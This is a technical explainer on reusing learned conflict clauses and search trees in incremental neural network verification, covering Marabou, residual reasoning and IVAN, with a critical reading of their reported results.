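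Clauses learned on a smaller input region may not hold on a larger one, as the three-neuron network with undesired outputs y ≥ 2.2 shows. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the verifier learned "*a* active" and "*b* active", and then refuted the case where both are active, which gave the third clause. Now let x₁ and x₂ range from −1.5 to 1.5. At the input (1.4, −1.5), *a* is inactive and the output is 2.9, so the first clause excludes a counterexample. The three old clauses also contradict each other, so a verifier that reused them would report UNSAT for the larger region without computing any bounds.

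Many related queries are not refinements of each other. In a robustness check, the queries for the rival labels share an input region, but an output in which "3" beats the correct label need not be one in which "5" does, so neither query can inherit learned conflicts from the other.

Conflicts are worth inheriting only from queries that were SAT or timed out. If the earlier query was UNSAT, its region contains no counterexample, so neither does any part of it, and the verifier can answer the refined query immediately. Conflicts from SAT or timed-out queries are just as reliable as those from UNSAT queries, because the verifier separately proved that each refuted subproblem has no counterexample.

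### How a later query uses them

Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts together with the query that produced each one. The search then runs as follows:

1. At the start of a query, load the clauses from all earlier queries that it refines into a SAT solver.
2. Compute bounds for a subproblem as usual. If they prove it UNSAT, store the trail as a conflict and move on. Skip the storing if an existing conflict consists of some of the same phases, since it already covers the new one.
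3. If the bounds settle nothing, pass the current phases to the SAT solver. Discard the subproblem if the phases contradict the inherited clauses.
4. If the clauses imply further phases, fix those too, which gives the verifier more linear constraints to work with.
5. Split another neuron by the verifier's usual rule.

Conflicts learned during one query only take effect in later queries. This loses little, because the method doesn't try to shorten the trails, and a clause built from a full trail rules out nothing new in the search tree it came from.

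Even a naive clause can help in the next query, as it can after a restart, because the next query builds a new tree. Suppose the first query split *c* first and refuted the trail "*c* active, *a* inactive". If the second query splits *a* first, the clause forces *c* to be inactive in the branch where *a* is inactive. If it splits *c* first again, the clause forces *a* to be active in the branch where *c* is active, so the verifier doesn't refute the same leaf twice.

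The SAT solver can also combine clauses. If the first query refuted both phases of some neuron below a trail, the two clauses together rule out the trail itself. In the second query, the solver can therefore prune a large subtree in one step, even if the first query refuted it leaf by leaf.

### Three tests

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without reuse on three tasks. The figures below are averages per task, apart from the numbers solved.

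| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Prunings and implied phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius (MNIST digits) | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting (spacecraft docking) | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Minimal feature sets (traffic signs) | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.14 | 2.30 |

The *robustness radius* of an image is the largest pixel change that cannot alter its label. The procedure brackets it between a radius known to be safe and one that has a counterexample, then tests a radius in between. An UNSAT result raises the lower end, while a SAT result reduces the upper end to the distance of the counterexample, which may be smaller than the radius tested. After a timeout, the procedure leaves both ends unchanged and tries another radius. It stops once the ends are within 0.001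 of each other. Each query reuses the conflicts from all earlier queries with a larger radius.

The test used 1,000 images and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Reusing learned conflicts raised the number of images solved by 16%, but more than 800 remained unsolved with or without reuse.

The average times probably cover only solved images. If they covered all 1,000 images, with unsolved ones counted at the time limit, the limit would have to be at least 315.6 seconds, since no average can exceed it. The 815 unsolved images would then push the average with reuse above 257 seconds, which is higher than the reported average. If each version's average covers the images that version solved, the average with reuse includes some harder images, and the speed-up of 1.35 understates the benefit.

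The second task comes from training a neural network as a safety certificate for a spacecraft-docking controller. The certificate is meant to show that the spacecraft reaches its target and avoids unsafe states. Training alternates with verification, and each counterexample the verifier finds goes into the training data for the next round.

The verifier has five seconds for its first attempt at a query. If it runs out of time, it halves the widest input range and tries each half with a limit 1.5 times as long. It repeats this process for up to 1,200 seconds in total. Each half is a refinement of the region it came from, so conflicts accumulate with every split.

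The training run produced 680 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 that needed no input splitting, because conflicts cannot help there. Those queries took at most five seconds each, so including them would lower the speed-up only from 1.92 to about 1.88 at worst. The two queries that timed out without reuse also have little effect on the speed-up, since together they account for at most five seconds of the baseline's average.

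The third task is to explain a classification by finding a small set of pixels that, if held fixed, keep the label the same however the others change. The procedure starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free whole groups, beginning with the least important. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the procedure splits the group and tries the parts. Each part frees fewer pixels, which gives a smaller input region, so its query can inherit conflicts from the query for the whole group. After a success, the procedure moves on to different pixels, and the next query cannot inherit conflicts.

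Selection matters much more here because the averages cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced conflicts a later query could inherit. For those 70, the sets shrank by only 0.5%. If reuse changed nothing for the other 930, the average improvement over all 1,000 images is 0.3 features.

Elsaleh and colleagues put more weight on how quickly the sets shrink. For about the first 20 seconds, the two versions performed roughly the same, though the baseline was sometimes slightly ahead because recording conflicts takes time. After that, the version with reuse tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

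### Why so few uses?

The verifier recorded about 13 conflicts for every pruning or implied phase in the robustness test, 5 in the docking test and 40 in the traffic sign test. One clause can prune several subproblems, and many conflicts come from queries that no later query refines, so these ratios don't show what fraction of the clauses were useful.

Still, one would expect low numbers from naive clauses. A clause with 30 literals has no effect by itself until the new trail contains 29 of the 30 phases whose combination it forbids. Bounds are also tighter in a smaller input region, so they may refute the branch before the trail gets that long.

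It is harder to explain how so few uses could save so much time. If the whole gain came from the conflicts, each use would have saved about 10 seconds in the robustness test and 24 in the docking test. Pruning near the root could easily save 10 seconds in the robustness test. But the docking searches recorded only about eight conflicts each, so pruning in those searches can't have replaced a large subtree.

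Timeouts may explain part of the docking result. When a first attempt narrowly misses its five-second limit, the verifier starts two more, with 7.5 seconds each, and these may split again. A single pruning that lets the first attempt finish in time could therefore save 15 seconds or more. The paper is inconsistent about whether the figures of 7.9 and 1.7 are averages per task or per attempt. If they are per attempt, there were more uses per task and each one saved less.

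Some of the gain may not come from reusing conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it can add and remove constraints between queries without encoding the network again. If the baseline lacked this feature, the measured gain includes the time the feature saved. The results don't include a version with the feature but without inherited conflicts, which would show how much of the gain comes from reuse.

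The obvious improvement is to store shorter conflicts, such as those PICID extracts from its proofs, because they would take effect earlier in the new search. The refinement argument applies to conflicts of any length. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the conflicts to future work. They also suggest using the conflicts to decide which neurons to split, which PICID already does within a single query.

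### When the network itself changes

A refinement must use the same network, because the proof relies on every neuron keeping its phase. Retraining the network or rounding its weights may make a previously impossible combination of phases possible.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) identifies a special case in which clauses can still carry over. It uses *abstraction*, which merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the undesired outputs are those above some threshold, UNSAT for the small network implies UNSAT for the original. But a counterexample for the small network may not be one for the original. If it isn't, the verifier splits a merged neuron back into two and searches the slightly larger network, normally from scratch.

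In their example, outputs above 14 are undesired. The input (0, 1) gives 16 in the small network but only 9 in the original, so it is a false counterexample. Before finding this input, the verifier had refuted the case where a merged neuron is active. The larger network has two neurons in place of the merged one and inherits the clause ¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂, which rules out both being active.

The clause is valid because each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights. If both original neurons are active, so is the merged one. The small network's output is also at least as high as the large network's, so a counterexample with both neurons active would be a counterexample to the small network with the merged neuron active. (The same argument seems to work if only one of the two is active, which would give two single-literal clauses.) This holds for neurons that raise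 the output when their value rises. For neurons with the opposite effect, the clause requires at least one of the two to be active.

Residual reasoning, like conflict inheritance, passes on a real constraint, but the verifier may apply it only under a *guard condition*. The two searches must have made matching splits in the earlier layers, in the same layer and on the neurons in question. In the later layers, the verifier must already have split every neuron, and each must have the phase that favours a high output. The verifier can therefore use a clause about an early layer only very deep in the search.

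Elboher and colleagues tested residual reasoning on 1,080 queries about the aircraft collision avoidance networks, with a two-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the search visited 21.5% fewer states on average. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. The bookkeeping took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run, which helps explain the slower cases.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, which handles arbitrary changes to the weights as long as the architecture stays the same. IVAN reuses the old search tree but no clauses. The leaves of the tree still cover every possible case for any network with this architecture, so IVAN can start there and skip the subproblems above them. It computes a new bound for every leaf and splits further where the bound is too weak. Because the old tree only guides the search,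 a tree that suits the new network badly slows verification but doesn't make the answer incorrect.

IVAN also scores each split in the old tree by how much it improved the bound, using the smaller of the improvements on its two sides. It averages these scores for each neuron and combines the averages with the rule that chooses new splits. It also removes poor splits from the old tree, keeping one of the two subtrees below each. In the paper's small example, a search from scratch computes nine bounds, a search from the old leaves computes five, and a search that first removes a poor split computes three.

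The experiments mostly used networks whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 16 bits. By geometric mean, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the same verifier starting from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on the collision avoidance networks. In the best case, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. Easy queries became slightly slower.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar idea to Reluplex. It solves the leaves of the old search again for the modified network, starting with those closest to the old network's counterexample if there was one. Here too, the verifier uses an old UNSAT result only to guide the later search. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the result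 for a similar network as a template.

Ugare and colleagues point out that general logic solvers also reuse what they have learned, but only when constraints are added or removed, whereas changing a network's weights alters nearly all the constraints. They tested how much change IVAN can handle by altering every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a search from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the altered networks.
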